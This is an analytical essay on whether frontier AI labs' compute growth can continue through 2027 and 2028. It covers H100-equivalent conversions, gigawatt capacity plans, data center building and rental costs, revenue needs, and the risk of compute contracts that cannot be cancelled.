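# Whether AI compute growth can continue through 2027 and 2028: accessible markets, lead times and the power to cancel

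## The question and the units it is measured in

Compute is the computing power that companies use to train and run artificial intelligence (AI) models, and it requires specialised chips, data centers and electricity. It is the largest expense for frontier labs, the companies that develop the most capable models. One such lab, Anthropic, spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure from January to June 2026, nearly four times the $2.33 billion it spent a year earlier, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books on what it costs*. The leading labs have been increasing their compute about three- or fourfold each year, funded by fast-growing revenue and outside investors. Whether that pace can last through 2027 and 2028 depends largely on how much customers will pay for AI. If they pay less than the labs expect, the damage will depend on how much compute the labs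 have ordered and can no longer cancel.

### Ordering ahead of demand

A lab has to order compute one to two years before it knows what customers will pay for it. Suppose a lab orders compute that will cost $100 billion a year once delivered, but demand stops growing before delivery and the lab's revenue can cover only $60 billion a year. The lab now has $40 billion a year of compute that it can't pay for from revenue. If it can cancel that part on 90 days' notice, it loses about $10 billion. If it signed for five years with no right to cancel, it owes $200 billion, less whatever it can recover by renting the chips to someone else, so the same forecasting mistake costs up to twenty times as much.

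Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, described a more extreme version to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"* (2026). Anthropic began 2026 with about $10 billion in annualized revenue, after growing roughly tenfold a year. If that growth continued, the figure would reach $100 billion at the end of 2026 and $1 trillion at the end of 2027. Amodei could in principle order $1 trillion a year of compute to match, a $5 trillion commitment over five years. If revenue then came to $800 billion, he said, nothing could save the company from bankruptcy. The result would be the same if revenue grew fivefold instead of tenfold, or if the growth came a year late. So he orders less compute than the trend implies and accepts that he may have to turn customers away.

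The example is harsh because the lab commits every dollar it expects to earn and cannot exit its contracts. A lab with wider margins or better exit terms would survive a larger revenue shortfall. But the mismatch is real. At the end of October 2026, Anthropic's revenue was running at about $81 billion a year and its spending commitments came to about $900.9 billion, of which $70.7 billion fell due within twelve months of September 30, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Run-Rate Revenue Jumps $10B To $81B*. Its customers have made few commitments that long. Many can reduce or cancel their spending at any time, as Muppidi and Hirsch (2026) note in *Seven numbers that explain Anthropic's business after IPO announcement*.

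### Chips, operations and gigawatts

An operation is one arithmetic step, such as multiplying two numbers, and a chip's speed is the number of operations it can perform per second. Nvidia's H100, the usual reference chip, has a peak speed of 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, a low-precision format common in AI work. *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), from the research group Epoch AI, divides other chips' peak speeds by this figure to express them in H100-equivalents. Epoch AI calculates that Google's TPUv7, for example, equals about 2.3 H100-equivalents. The unit makes it possible to add up chips from Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei. It covers only peak arithmetic speed, and Epoch AI cautions that a chip's real usefulness varies with the task.

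Companies usually describe large deals in gigawatts (billions of watts) of data center capacity. How much computing a gigawatt provides depends on the chips. The figures below use Epoch AI's power and speed values for three common chips, and the power values include each chip's share of the surrounding computer equipment.

| Chip | Watts per chip | H100-equivalents per chip | H100-equivalents per gigawatt |
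|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 1,453 | 1.00 | about 690,000 |
| Amazon Trainium2 | 871 | 0.66 | about 750,000 |
| Nvidia GB200 | 2,090 | 2.53 | about 1,210,000 |

Newer chips do more computation with the same electricity, so compute grows faster than electrical capacity, which is measured in gigawatts. OpenAI's electrical capacity roughly tripled in 2025, while its compute roughly quadrupled.

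Gigawatt figures are also ambiguous. Some companies count only the power their computers draw, while others count the power used by the whole facility, including cooling, which can be 1.1 to 1.7 times as much. OpenAI disclosed 1.9 gigawatts for the end of 2025 without saying which it meant. Epoch AI assigns a 90 percent probability to the figure covering only the computers.

### What a lab does with its compute

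Training adjusts a model's internal numbers on large amounts of data until the model performs well. Inference is running a trained model for customers or the lab's own staff. Labs also spend heavily on experiments before a final training run, which they usually count with training as research and development. OpenAI divided its 2025 compute about evenly between research and development and inference, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Anthropic leaned much further towards research. At most 27 percent of its compute bill in the first half of 2026 went on serving customers, according to an estimate in Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*.

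A lab can move much of its compute between training and inference. In a toy model Amodei gave Patel, a lab pays $100 billion a year for compute and uses half for training and half for inference. Inference brings in $150 billion of revenue, so the lab makes a $50 billion profit. If revenue is only $90 billion and the compute bill stays the same, inference needs only $30 billion of compute, training gets the other $70 billion, and the lab loses $10 billion. Overbuilding, which means having or owing payment for more compute than revenue can support, can therefore show up as a financial loss and an unusually large research program, with no chips sitting idle.

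The amount of compute "AI" has depends on what is counted. A training system is the set of linked chips on which a lab trains one model. According to *Slowdown After 2028*, an essay on compute trends, OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022 on about 24,000 Nvidia A100 chips, which together could perform at most 7.2 × 10^18 operations per second at 16-bit precision. Multiplying a system's operations per second by its running time gives the total operations in a training run, which is what researchers usually mean by training compute. A hundred days at GPT-4's peak rate would be about 6 × 10^25 operations, though real runs fall well short of the peak.

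A lab has far more compute in total than one such system provides. At the end of 2025, OpenAI had about 1.74 million H100-equivalents, with a 90 percent interval from 1.25 to 2.19 million. Epoch AI judges that one million would be enough for dozens of simultaneous GPT-4-scale training runs.

The world's stock is larger still. Chip makers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by then. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that roughly 16 million were running if installation takes one quarter, or 12 million if it takes two. Epoch AI's median estimates for the five best-equipped labs (OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI) add up to 6.1 million, a little under two fifths of the 16 million. While that gap remains, a lab's compute can grow faster than the world's stock if the lab rents a larger share of it.

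### Who builds, owns and rents

OpenAI and Anthropic own almost none of the chips they use. Most belong to hyperscalers, the largest cloud and internet companies. Epoch AI estimates that these companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) together owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. They use some of it for their own models and products, and all except Meta run cloud businesses that rent compute to others. Neoclouds, smaller cloud companies that specialise in AI, also rent out compute. CoreWeave is the largest, and others include Lambda and Nscale.

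Cloud companies rely on landlords, investors and lenders. A developer may build a data center and lease it to the company that installs the chips. Outside investors may own part of a data center through a joint venture, and a company can borrow against a data center or its chips.

One deal shows how these firms depend on each other. Anthropic has reportedly committed $35 billion to Lambda for capacity at a 350-megawatt Texas data center that Hut 8 is developing, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Could Steal SpaceX's IPO Crown*. Nvidia is one of Lambda's backers. Either side can cancel $34.9 billion of the agreement if Lambda doesn't secure a lease on a facility in time, Tom's Hardware reports. Anthropic's payments thus help cover Lambda's rent and chip costs. If a lab cancels a contract like this one, the surplus chips still exist, and the loss falls on their owner, who may still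 owe money on them. A lab's excess capacity can therefore differ greatly from the industry's.

Amazon, Google and Microsoft are at once Anthropic's investors, suppliers, distributors and competitors. Anthropic warned prospective shareholders that the three companies' incentives "may not be fully aligned" with its own, Reuters reported in *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals*. SpaceXAI, a rival lab, rents an entire data center to Anthropic.

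### Costs, revenue and dates

Capital expenditure, or capex, is the money an owner spends to build and equip a data center. A lab that rents pays a yearly cost instead, which Amodei put at roughly $10 billion to $15 billion per gigawatt. Epoch AI estimates that worldwide AI capex will approach $1 trillion a year in 2026. Adding the labs' compute bills to that sum would count the same equipment twice, since owners recover their capex from the rent. The headline value of a contract is a third measure, a total over many years. Anthropic's commitment of at least $110 billion to Amazon, for example, runs from May 2026 to April 2036, which averages $11 billion a year.

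Run-rate revenue is recent revenue scaled up to a full year. Anthropic multiplies the last 28 days of sales to customers who pay by usage by 13, then adds twelve times its monthly subscription income, according to a Reuters Breakingviews column quoted by Willison (2026). On September 30, 2026, this came to about $71 billion. Booked revenue, the amount a company has recorded, was about $35 billion over the preceding twelve months, as Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. Both numbers are correct, but the booked figure includes months when the company was much smaller. If sales held steady, the two would meet within a year. Run-rate revenue is the better guide to how large a compute bill a lab can pay next, but it is easier to misread. In September 2026, several outlets reported nearly $70 billion for OpenAI when its own measure gave almost $50 billion. Ghosh explains in *OpenAI's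 revenue run rate is $20 billion lower than reported* that this happened mainly because someone had adjusted the figure to match the way Anthropic counts sales through cloud partners.

Lead time and notice period matter most for the risk. Lead time is the time between deciding to add compute and having it in use. Anthropic has told investors that it buys capacity 12 to 18 months ahead. Notice period is the time between a party announcing that it is cancelling and the end of its duty to pay. From early 2027, Anthropic can leave its large contract with SpaceXAI on 90 days' notice. Its Amazon contract is take-or-pay, so Anthropic owes the agreed minimum whether or not it uses the compute.

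A company also needs time to recognise that demand has slowed, a delay known as the detection lag. If the lab with $40 billion a year of surplus takes three months to detect the slowdown and then gives 90 days' notice, it loses about $20 billion over half a year, twice the earlier figure.

Labs don't rent all their compute by the month because shorter commitments cost more. Anthropic secured $5 billion of compute through short-term commitments that cost significantly more than multiyear ones, and it named them as a primary driver of its $567 million operating loss in the third quarter of 2026, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Heads Into IPO With $567M Operating Loss, 1,127% Revenue Growth*.

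### Why the date of a slowdown matters

Model capability has so far grown roughly logarithmically with compute. Each time a lab multiplies training compute by the same factor, test results improve by about the same amount. Amodei told Patel that Anthropic sees this both in pretraining, where a model learns to predict text, and in reinforcement learning, where it practises tasks and receives a score. He also listed other inputs, including the quantity and quality of data.

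A logarithmic relation means that steady progress requires compute to keep multiplying. A hundredfold increase takes 3.3 years at fourfold annual growth and more than 11 years at 1.5-fold. *Slowdown After 2028* applies this reasoning to the period since ChatGPT appeared. If training compute grows three to four times more slowly after 2027–2029, repeating the scaling of those roughly six years would take another 20 to 25. The essay's conclusion that crucial capabilities might then take decades holds only if the models of about 2030 lack those capabilities and newer training methods don't make up the difference.

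Slower compute growth would not halt AI progress. Epoch AI points out that the stock of compute can keep growing for years on flat spending, that chips will still improve, and that researchers can develop better models with a fixed amount of compute. But the timing of a slowdown still matters a lot to any forecast that relies on scaling, because one more year of fourfold growth multiplies compute by as much as nearly three and a half years of 1.5-fold annual growth.

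## What is growing threefold a year

"Threefold a year" is the usual shorthand for the growth of AI compute, but people apply it to the gigawatts the industry builds, to the compute of a single lab and to the world's stock of chips. These grow at different rates, and the differences compound. Over three years, a quantity that triples annually grows 27-fold, and one that quadruples grows 64-fold.

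### The quantities behind the figure

Amodei told Patel in February 2026 that the whole AI industry was probably building 10 to 15 gigawatts of compute that year. He expected annual additions to roughly triple each year, to 30 to 40 gigawatts in 2027, 100 in 2028 and perhaps 300 in 2029, though he said he was doing the math in his head. Chip sales suggest that his starting point was low. The world's stock of AI chips tripled in 2025 to about 20 million H100-equivalents, so chip makers must have sold about 13 million that year. Even if all that compute came from chips as efficient as Nvidia's GB200, it would need about 11 gigawatts, and sales have grown a lot since.

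Other people use the threefold figure for a single lab. Patel (2026), in *Why compute might get 10x more expensive in coming years*, assumes that a lab's compute triples each year and asks how revenue could then grow tenfold. The best evidence for a single lab comes from OpenAI, whose power capacity roughly tripled each year, from 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Its compute grew faster, from about 103,000 H100-equivalents to 1.74 million over the same two years, which is 17-fold, or about fourfold a year.

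*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders, Rahman and Heim, 2025), cited in Heffernan's *The 2030 Compute Landscape*, found that leading systems do about 1.34 times as much computation per watt each year as the year before. Three times 1.34 is about four, which accounts for the difference. By the same conversion, compute would roughly quadruple if gigawatts tripled as Amodei describes.

Even OpenAI's growth figures are uncertain. The company rounds its power capacity to the nearest 0.1 gigawatts, so its growth in 2024 could have been from 2.2-fold to 4.3-fold. Over 2024 and 2025 together, the range narrows to between 2.7-fold and 3.6-fold a year. When Epoch AI estimated OpenAI's compute from reported cloud spending instead of power, it got a higher figure for the end of 2024 (506,000 H100-equivalents instead of 384,000) and a slightly lower one for the end of 2025, which reduces the estimated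 growth in 2025 from 4.5-fold to 3.2-fold. Epoch AI prefers the power method because OpenAI disclosed its power capacity directly.

Growth in the world's stock of AI computing power is slowing. The stock has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022 (Emberson, *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*), but it grew only 2.6-fold in the year to the second quarter of 2026 (Li, *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*). It is slowing because sales are growing more slowly. The computing power of the chips sold each quarter grew about sixfold in 2023 and has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024 (Epoch AI, *Trends in AI*, 2026). When additions grow more slowly than the stock, the stock's growth rate falls towards theirs. For example, if sales rose from 13 million H100-equivalents in 2025 to 33 million in 2026, the stock would grow from 20 million to 53 million, a 2.7-fold increase.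 If sales grew at the same rate for another year, the stock would reach about 137 million, a 2.6-fold increase.

Epoch AI sees some signs that sales growth has slowed further since 2024, but they are not statistically significant. They may reflect a lull between chip generations, since Nvidia had recorded no sales of its new Rubin chips by the end of July 2026. By contrast, Epoch AI estimates that Broadcom, which makes TPUs for Google, doubled the compute it shipped from the second quarter of 2026 to the third, reaching 2 million H100-equivalents.

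These figures all use peak arithmetic speed, which understates how much more work the chips can do for customers. Li estimates that the world's capacity for agentic inference, in which a model carries out long tasks in many steps, grew 4.6-fold in the same year. Epoch AI's index of this capacity counts how many requests with very long texts a chip could serve at once, so the size and speed of the chip's memory matter too. The index measures potential, and in a test with the model Kimi K3, Nvidia's GB300 delivered about half the predicted throughput, as the technology site iXBT reports in *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026). The jump is also partly a one-off, because by this index a GB300 has eight times the capacity of the older H200, while Rubin should add only a further factor of 2.2.

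Spending has generally grown more slowly than compute. Hyperscalers had been raising their capex by a fairly steady 70 percent a year when Epoch AI wrote about the labs' share of the world's compute in May 2026, but that growth has since sped up. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle spent $230 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 118 percent more than a year earlier, according to Understanding AI's *19 charts that explain the state of AI* (2026). Analysts expect the five to spend well over $1 trillion in 2027, but the third-quarter pace is already $920 billion a year.

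Compute spending has been growing faster than that at the two big independent labs, about fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI, according to Josh You in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. Anthropic spent $433 million in all of 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026.

| Quantity | Growth per year | Period | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gigawatts the industry builds each year | about 3× | 2026–2029 (projection) | Amodei, in Patel |
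| OpenAI's power capacity | about 3× | end of 2023 to end of 2025 | Epoch AI |
| OpenAI's compute | about 4× | end of 2023 to end of 2025 | Epoch AI |
| World stock of AI compute | 3.3× | since 2022 | Emberson |
| World stock of AI compute | about 3× | 2025 | Epoch AI |
| World stock of AI compute | 2.6× | second quarter of 2025 to second quarter of 2026 | Li |
| Compute of newly sold chips | 2.5× | since 2024 | Epoch AI |
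| Hyperscaler capex | about 1.7× | trend up to early 2026 | Epoch AI |
| Capex of five hyperscalers | 2.2× | third quarter of 2025 to third quarter of 2026 | Understanding AI |
| Compute spending, Anthropic and OpenAI | 4× and 3× | recent years | You |
| Largest training systems | 3.55× | 2022–2026 | worked out below from chip counts |
| Operations used to train a frontier model | 5× | since 2020 | Epoch AI |

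### Spending and price-performance

Compute can grow because companies spend more or because each dollar buys more, and the two factors multiply. The largest training systems show this split. In 2022, GPT-4's system could perform 7.2 × 10^18 operations per second at 16-bit precision. By 2024, the largest system had about 100,000 H100s and could perform 10^20. OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, was to have 400,000 to 500,000 of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips in 2026, for about 1.1 × 10^21. That would be nearly 160 times the 2022 figure, or growth of about 3.55-fold a year.

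A system of 100,000 H100s cost $4 billion to $5 billion to build, including networking and buildings. The planned compute at Abilene would cost $22 billion to $28 billion, so the price of a leading system rose about 2.35-fold a year. The cost per chip rose from about $45,000 to $55,000, but each new chip does 2.5 times as much arithmetic, so a dollar bought about twice as much compute after two years, or 1.4 times as much each year. Multiplying 2.35 by 1.4 gives 3.3, the yearly growth from 2024 to 2026. The four-year average is a little higher because systems grew faster between 2022 and 2024. On a logarithmic scale, about 70 percent of the growth since 2024 came from spending more. If spending stopped rising, compute would grow only about 1.4-fold a year.

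The 2026 endpoint of this trend was a planned figure, and Abilene seems to have fallen behind the plan. According to Epoch AI, the site was still less powerful in September 2026 than Amazon's Project Rainier campus in Indiana, which had roughly 670,000 H100-equivalents by the middle of the year. But SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis has reached the planned scale, with an estimated 1.5 million H100-equivalents, or about 1.5 × 10^21 operations per second at 16-bit precision. Anthropic rents part of the site, so this is an upper limit on any training system there. The growth rate also depends on the endpoints chosen. Pilz and colleagues found that leading AI supercomputers had grown only about 2.5-fold a year.

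Training compute grows faster than training systems because labs also run the systems for longer. Heffernan reports Epoch AI's estimate that training runs lengthened about 1.5-fold a year. Multiplying that by the 3.55-fold annual growth in training systems gives 5.3, close to the fivefold growth in operations per model. Runs can't keep lengthening at this rate for long, because a 100-day run that lengthened by half every year would take more than a year by the fourth year.

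More recent data show slightly faster improvement in price-performance. Epoch AI divided the combined speed of all the AI chips sold each quarter by what buyers paid for them, adjusted for inflation. From 2023 to 2025, performance per dollar rose 49 percent a year, with a 90 percent interval from 36 to 66 percent. It rose only about 6 percent a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as Blackwell chips took over. The calculation leaves out servers and buildings, and it counts Google's and Amazon's chips at what those companies pay their manufacturers, which is less than an outside customer would pay.

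These rates are reasonably consistent. Multiplying 1.7-fold capex growth by a 1.49-fold improvement in chips gives 2.5, which matches the growth in newly sold compute. If capex kept growing at late 2026's rate of 118 percent, and chips kept improving at the same rate as before, new compute would grow about 3.2-fold a year. The calculation is crude because not all capex goes on AI chips, and some pays for buildings that will receive their chips later.

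Labs that rent chips do not automatically benefit when chips improve. Patel wrote that short-term rental prices had risen by more than 40 percent since February 2026, and Google reportedly pays SpaceX roughly twice the short-term rate for a large block of chips. Anthropic's fourfold growth in spending may therefore have bought less than fourfold growth in compute during 2026.

### Outgrowing the rest of the industry

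A lab's AI compute can grow faster than the world's total only while the lab's share of that total rises. Epoch AI worked out in May 2026 how long that could last. Once the leading labs use most of the world's AI compute, their compute can grow only as fast as the total.

Epoch AI's example has two labs that together use 20 percent of the world's AI compute, roughly where it thinks OpenAI and Anthropic were. Their compute quadruples each year while the world's triples. Their share is then multiplied by 4/3 every year:

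share after t years = 20% × (4/3)^t

The two labs' share of the world's compute doubles in about 2.4 years, the solution to (4/3)^t = 2 (Epoch AI rounds this to 2.5), and reaches 80 percent within five years. Starting from the end of 2025, their share would be 36 percent at the end of 2027 and 47 percent at the end of 2028, which would still leave more than half of the world's compute for them to expand into.

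The result depends heavily on how fast the world's stock grows. At the 2.6-fold rate of the year to mid-2026, the same two labs would reach 47 percent at the end of 2027 and 73 percent at the end of 2028. The other leading labs want to grow too, and most of them also outgrew the world in 2025, as Epoch AI's median estimates show:

| Lab | End of 2024 (H100-equivalents) | End of 2025 (H100-equivalents) | Growth |
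|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 384,000 | 1,743,000 | 4.5× |
| Google DeepMind | 420,000 | 1,583,000 | 3.8× |
| Anthropic | 209,000 | 1,190,000 | 5.7× |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 248,000 | 996,000 | 4.0× |
| SpaceXAI | 203,000 | 615,000 | 3.0× |
| All five | 1,464,000 | 6,127,000 | 4.2× |

The five had about 38 percent of the world's running compute at the end of 2025. If their compute kept growing 4.2-fold a year and the world's grew 2.6-fold, they would need 62 percent of it at the end of 2026 and all of it at the end of 2027. So the five can't all repeat their 2025 growth through 2028 unless the world's compute grows faster.

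In practice they would run short of compute to take over before reaching 100 percent, because the rest serves smaller AI developers, openly available models, image and video generation, biology and recommendation systems. Meta has little reason to shut down the recommendation systems that choose posts and advertisements for its users, since they support a business with more than $200 billion a year in revenue.

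The estimates are uncertain, especially for labs inside larger companies. Epoch AI's 90 percent interval for DeepMind at the end of 2025 runs from 1.0 to 2.5 million H100-equivalents, because Google does not disclose how it divides its chips between DeepMind and other uses. Anthropic's growth in 2025 could have been less than threefold or more than tenfold at the extremes of its two intervals. The estimates also exclude the compute Microsoft uses to run OpenAI's models for its own customers, which could add up to about 25 percent to OpenAI's total.

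The example also treats the world's growth as fixed, even though the labs' own orders help to drive it. The jump in capex during 2026 suggests that the industry responds to demand. But once the labs have no share left to gain, fourfold annual growth in compute would require spending to grow 2.7-fold a year, even with chips improving 1.49-fold a year. From $1 trillion in 2027, spending would have to reach $2.7 trillion in 2028 and more than $7 trillion in 2029.

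### What the labs have and what they plan

No audited figures exist for the labs' compute in late 2026. Tom's Hardware notes that Anthropic's stock market filing gives no figure in gigawatts, and Epoch AI has not made a formal forecast for the end of the year. The available figures come from company targets, outside projections and remarks by executives.

| Company | End of 2025 | End of 2026 | End of 2027 | End of 2028 |
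|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.9 GW | 5–6 GW | "low double-digit" GW | no figure |
| Anthropic | 1.4 GW | about 5 GW | 9.5 GW | over 15 GW |
| SpaceX, including capacity it rents out | no figure | 2.5–3 GW | 13 GW or more | no figure |

The 2026 figure for OpenAI is an estimate by outside analysts, and the 2027 figure is an internal company forecast. Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, put its 2026 compute bill at $50 billion when he testified, about three times as much as in 2025. That spending is consistent with a fleet of roughly the size the analysts estimate. If "low double-digit" means 12 gigawatts, OpenAI's power capacity would grow about 2.9-fold in 2026 and 2.2-fold in 2027.

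The figures for Anthropic from 2026 onwards are projections by Measured AI, a newsletter on data center construction, reported in Parekh (2026), *AI: Anthropic's Mega Data Center Sprint*. The 1.4 gigawatts for 2025 is an estimate from a memo that OpenAI, a rival, wrote for its investors. On these numbers, Anthropic's capacity grows 3.6-fold in 2026, 1.9-fold in 2027 and about 1.6-fold in 2028.

Under current plans, the two labs' combined power capacity would grow from 3.3 gigawatts at the end of 2025 to about 10.5 at the end of 2026 and 21.5 at the end of 2027, roughly tripling in 2026 but only doubling in 2027. Allowing for more efficient chips, the labs' compute would grow about 2.7-fold in 2027, which is hardly faster than the world's stock of compute has been growing and short of the fourfold pace.

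SpaceX plans to grow much faster, but its plans are much less certain. It had 1.7 gigawatts on September 30, 2026. Its chief executive, Elon Musk, said in October that he would be surprised if it brought less than 13 gigawatts online by the end of 2027, according to IBTimes UK's *SpaceX in Mad Dash to Finish New Data Centres* (2026). The company would have to add at least 10 gigawatts in a single year, more than three times what it expects to have when that year begins. Musk named power, cooling and electrical equipment as constraints. Much of the capacity would also go to other companies. In mid-2026 SpaceXAI had about 1.1 million H100-equivalents for its own use, and Google was due to begin renting about 280,000 from SpaceX in October. Since SpaceX also rents to Anthropic, adding up the rows of the table would count some chips twice.

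Comparable figures for Google DeepMind and Meta Superintelligence Labs don't exist. Broadcom's TPU shipments in the third quarter of 2026 exceeded DeepMind's entire estimated compute at the end of 2025, but Google rents many TPUs to customers, including Anthropic. Google expected its cloud business to take just over half of its machine learning compute in 2026. Meta's Hyperion data center should have 3.7 million H100-equivalents by January 2028, according to Epoch AI. That is nearly four times the Meta lab's total compute at the end of 2025, though Meta may use part of Hyperion for recommendations. Hyperion would also be about 2.5 times the size of Colossus 2, the largest site today. If no one builds a bigger one by then, the largest data center will have grown about 2.2-fold a year.

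The figures for 2028 are the most likely to rise, because labs have not finished ordering for that year. Anthropic has committed to about 15 gigawatts so far. In November 2026 Musk said Anthropic had told him it would most probably want another 10 gigawatts from SpaceX. Musk would be the seller, and neither company has announced a contract. If all 10 gigawatts arrived by the end of 2028, Anthropic would have about 25 gigawatts, and its power capacity would grow 2.6-fold that year instead of 1.6-fold.

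## What a gigawatt costs and how it is paid for

Anthropic has already ordered about 15 gigawatts for 2028. Whether it can afford them depends on how much a gigawatt costs an owner to build and how much a lab pays each year to use one.

### Building a gigawatt

Estimates from 2025 ranged from $35 billion to $60 billion per gigawatt, and $40 billion to $50 billion was common. The low end came from the brokerage Bernstein, which priced a rack (a cabinet of linked chips) of Nvidia's GB200 systems at $5.9 million. Computing hardware made up $3.4 million of that and physical infrastructure the other $2.5 million, according to *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* (2025). Nvidia's own estimate was $50 billion to $60 billion, which Bernstein suspected was based on later, more expensive chips.

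Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips have now arrived. Foxconn, which assembles Nvidia's servers, expects a gigawatt of Vera Rubin systems to cost up to $47 billion, according to Wccftech's *Foxconn Pegs NVIDIA Vera Rubin AI Datacenter at $47 Billion Per Gigawatt*. Nearly 70 percent of that, $32.4 billion, would go to as many as 3,557 racks at about $9.1 million each. *SpaceX 10GW in 2027* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Knuhtsen and Nanos, 2026) uses $50 billion per gigawatt for capacity due in 2027.

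The highest figures come from Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. In June 2026 he said that gigawatt sites had started at $20 billion to $30 billion, now cost $50 billion to $60 billion and would soon reach $80 billion to $100 billion, according to El Financiero's *¿Cuánto cuesta construir una 'fábrica de IA'?* (2026). In October he put the cost at $50 billion, including land, power and cooling, according to Asianet Newsable's *Nvidia GTC Berlin Keynote*. So $50 billion is a reasonable figure for 2027, and $80 billion or more would apply to later systems. A higher cost per gigawatt doesn't necessarily make computing more expensive, because newer chips do more with the same electricity.

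### From building cost to yearly cost

An owner has to recover the building cost, with interest, before the equipment wears out or becomes obsolete. If the interest rate is r and the equipment lasts n years, the yearly charge is:

yearly charge = building cost × r / (1 − (1 + r)^−n)

Epoch AI uses this method in a cost model of a one-gigawatt site owned by an American hyperscaler. Each year the owner must recover 24 percent of the cost of servers and networking, but only 13 percent of the cost of the building, because it lasts longer. The yearly payments on a five-year loan at about 6 percent interest are also 24 percent of the amount borrowed. At Foxconn's prices, the owner must recover $7.8 billion a year for the racks and $1.9 billion for everything else. Electricity adds $1.3 billion by Foxconn's estimate, for a total of about $11 billion a year before maintenance, staff and taxes.

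Epoch AI's own total is lower, at $8.5 billion a year, because it prices the older GB200 systems. It also assumes cheaper electricity, at 8.34 cents per kilowatt-hour, and computers that draw 71 percent of their maximum power on average. With 14 percent extra for cooling and other overheads, the electricity bill is about $0.6 billion, a small part of the total even though electricity may be hard to obtain.

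Chip lifetime matters far more. Epoch AI's total rises to about $13 billion a year if the computing equipment lasts three years and falls to $7 billion if it lasts seven. The investor Michael Burry argues for three years or less. Dylan Patel, who runs the research firm SemiAnalysis, gave the case for and against such a short lifetime in an interview with Dwarkesh Patel, *Dylan Patel — Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks*. If buyers could get as many new chips as they wanted, an H100 that rented for $2 an hour in 2024 would rent for about $1 in 2026 and $0.70 in 2027, because newer chips do the same work more cheaply. But new chips are scarce, so the price depends on how much a customer can earn with the old one. Better models have raised those earnings, and some labs have signed two- to three-year deals for H100s at up to $2.40 an hour.

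The evidence so far favors longer chip lifetimes, but it comes from a period of shortage. If demand for AI stalled while chip makers kept delivering, old chips would lose value quickly, when their owners most needed the rental income.

A lab that rents also pays the owner's profit. Dylan Patel puts the cost of an H100 at $1.40 an hour over five years, compared with a typical rent of $2. At about 690,000 H100s per gigawatt, a gigawatt costs the owner $8.4 billion a year and the renter $12.1 billion. The renter's cost is in the middle of Amodei's range of $10 billion to $15 billion.

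That range applies only to long contracts. Huang said in October that a gigawatt could bring in about $40 billion a year. According to *Adding It Up* (Collins, 2026), that matches the price of three- to six-month deals, while contracts of five years or more pay between a quarter and just under half as much. Competition between labs for scarce compute could also raise the price of long contracts. In a later interview (*Dylan Patel*), SemiAnalysis founder Dylan Patel said that if OpenAI and Anthropic tried to take 70 percent or more of the world's new compute in 2028, they might have to pay $25 billion to $50 billion per gigawatt.

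### How much revenue the compute needs

In the toy model that Amodei gave Patel, the lab plans to use half of its $100 billion of compute for inference and earn $150 billion from it, or three dollars for each dollar of inference compute. The table shows the results at four levels of demand, in billions of dollars a year.

| Revenue | Compute serving customers | Compute left for training | Profit or loss |
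|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 20 | 80 | −40 |
| 100 | 33 | 67 | 0 |
| 150 (plan) | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 210 | 70 | 30 | 110 |

Revenue can fall a third short of the plan before the lab loses money. Every dollar of revenue above or below the plan changes profit by a dollar, because the compute bill stays the same. But higher revenue leaves less compute for research. The lab with $210 billion of revenue is very profitable but has only $30 billion of compute to train its next model, and could fall behind a rival that guessed demand correctly.

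If the lab meets its plan and then triples its compute bill to $300 billion the following year, its revenue must double from $150 billion to $300 billion to break even, and triple to keep the same profit margin. If the bill instead quadruples, revenue must reach about 2.7 times the previous year's to break even.

Amodei also used the model to explain why labs had been losing money. In another invented example, an AI model costs $1 billion to train, then earns $4 billion the following year and costs $1 billion to run, for a profit of $2 billion after training costs. But that same year the lab spends $10 billion training a successor, so the company loses $7 billion. These losses should end when training budgets stop multiplying.

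Patel doubted that labs would hold research to half of their compute if progress was so valuable. Amodei answered that returns diminish. Raising the training share from 50 to 70 percent gives a lab only 1.4 times as much training compute, and the lab might do better to spend the extra $20 billion on serving customers or hiring engineers. A lab can't put everything into training, because without revenue it couldn't raise money for the next year's compute.

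The weakest assumption is that each dollar spent on inference will keep bringing in three dollars of revenue. If competition halved prices and usage did not rise, $50 billion of inference would bring in $75 billion and the lab would lose $25 billion. Amodei expects margins to survive because so few companies can afford to compete. Patel replied that the three leading labs were not making a profit, and that a lab could charge a premium only while its model stayed ahead of the alternatives.

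More recent figures support Amodei on margins. Dylan Patel said in August 2026 that Anthropic's revenue had reached as much as $50 billion a year per gigawatt of inference, or 3.3 to 5 times what the compute cost. Anthropic needs a ratio that high because it devotes so much compute to research. If only 27 percent of a lab's compute serves customers, the lab must earn about $3.70 for each dollar it spends on inference to cover its whole compute bill.

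### What 2028 would cost

The next table multiplies the capacities that companies have planned or discussed for 2028 by $10 billion to $15 billion per gigawatt. The last column shows the revenue that would match Amodei's plan, in which revenue is one and a half times the compute bill. These figures are calculated from other people's round numbers and are not a forecast.

| Capacity in use | Yearly cost | Revenue at Amodei's planned ratio |
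|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 15 GW | $150–225 billion | $225–338 billion |
| Anthropic with 10 GW more from SpaceX, 25 GW | $250–375 billion | $375–563 billion |
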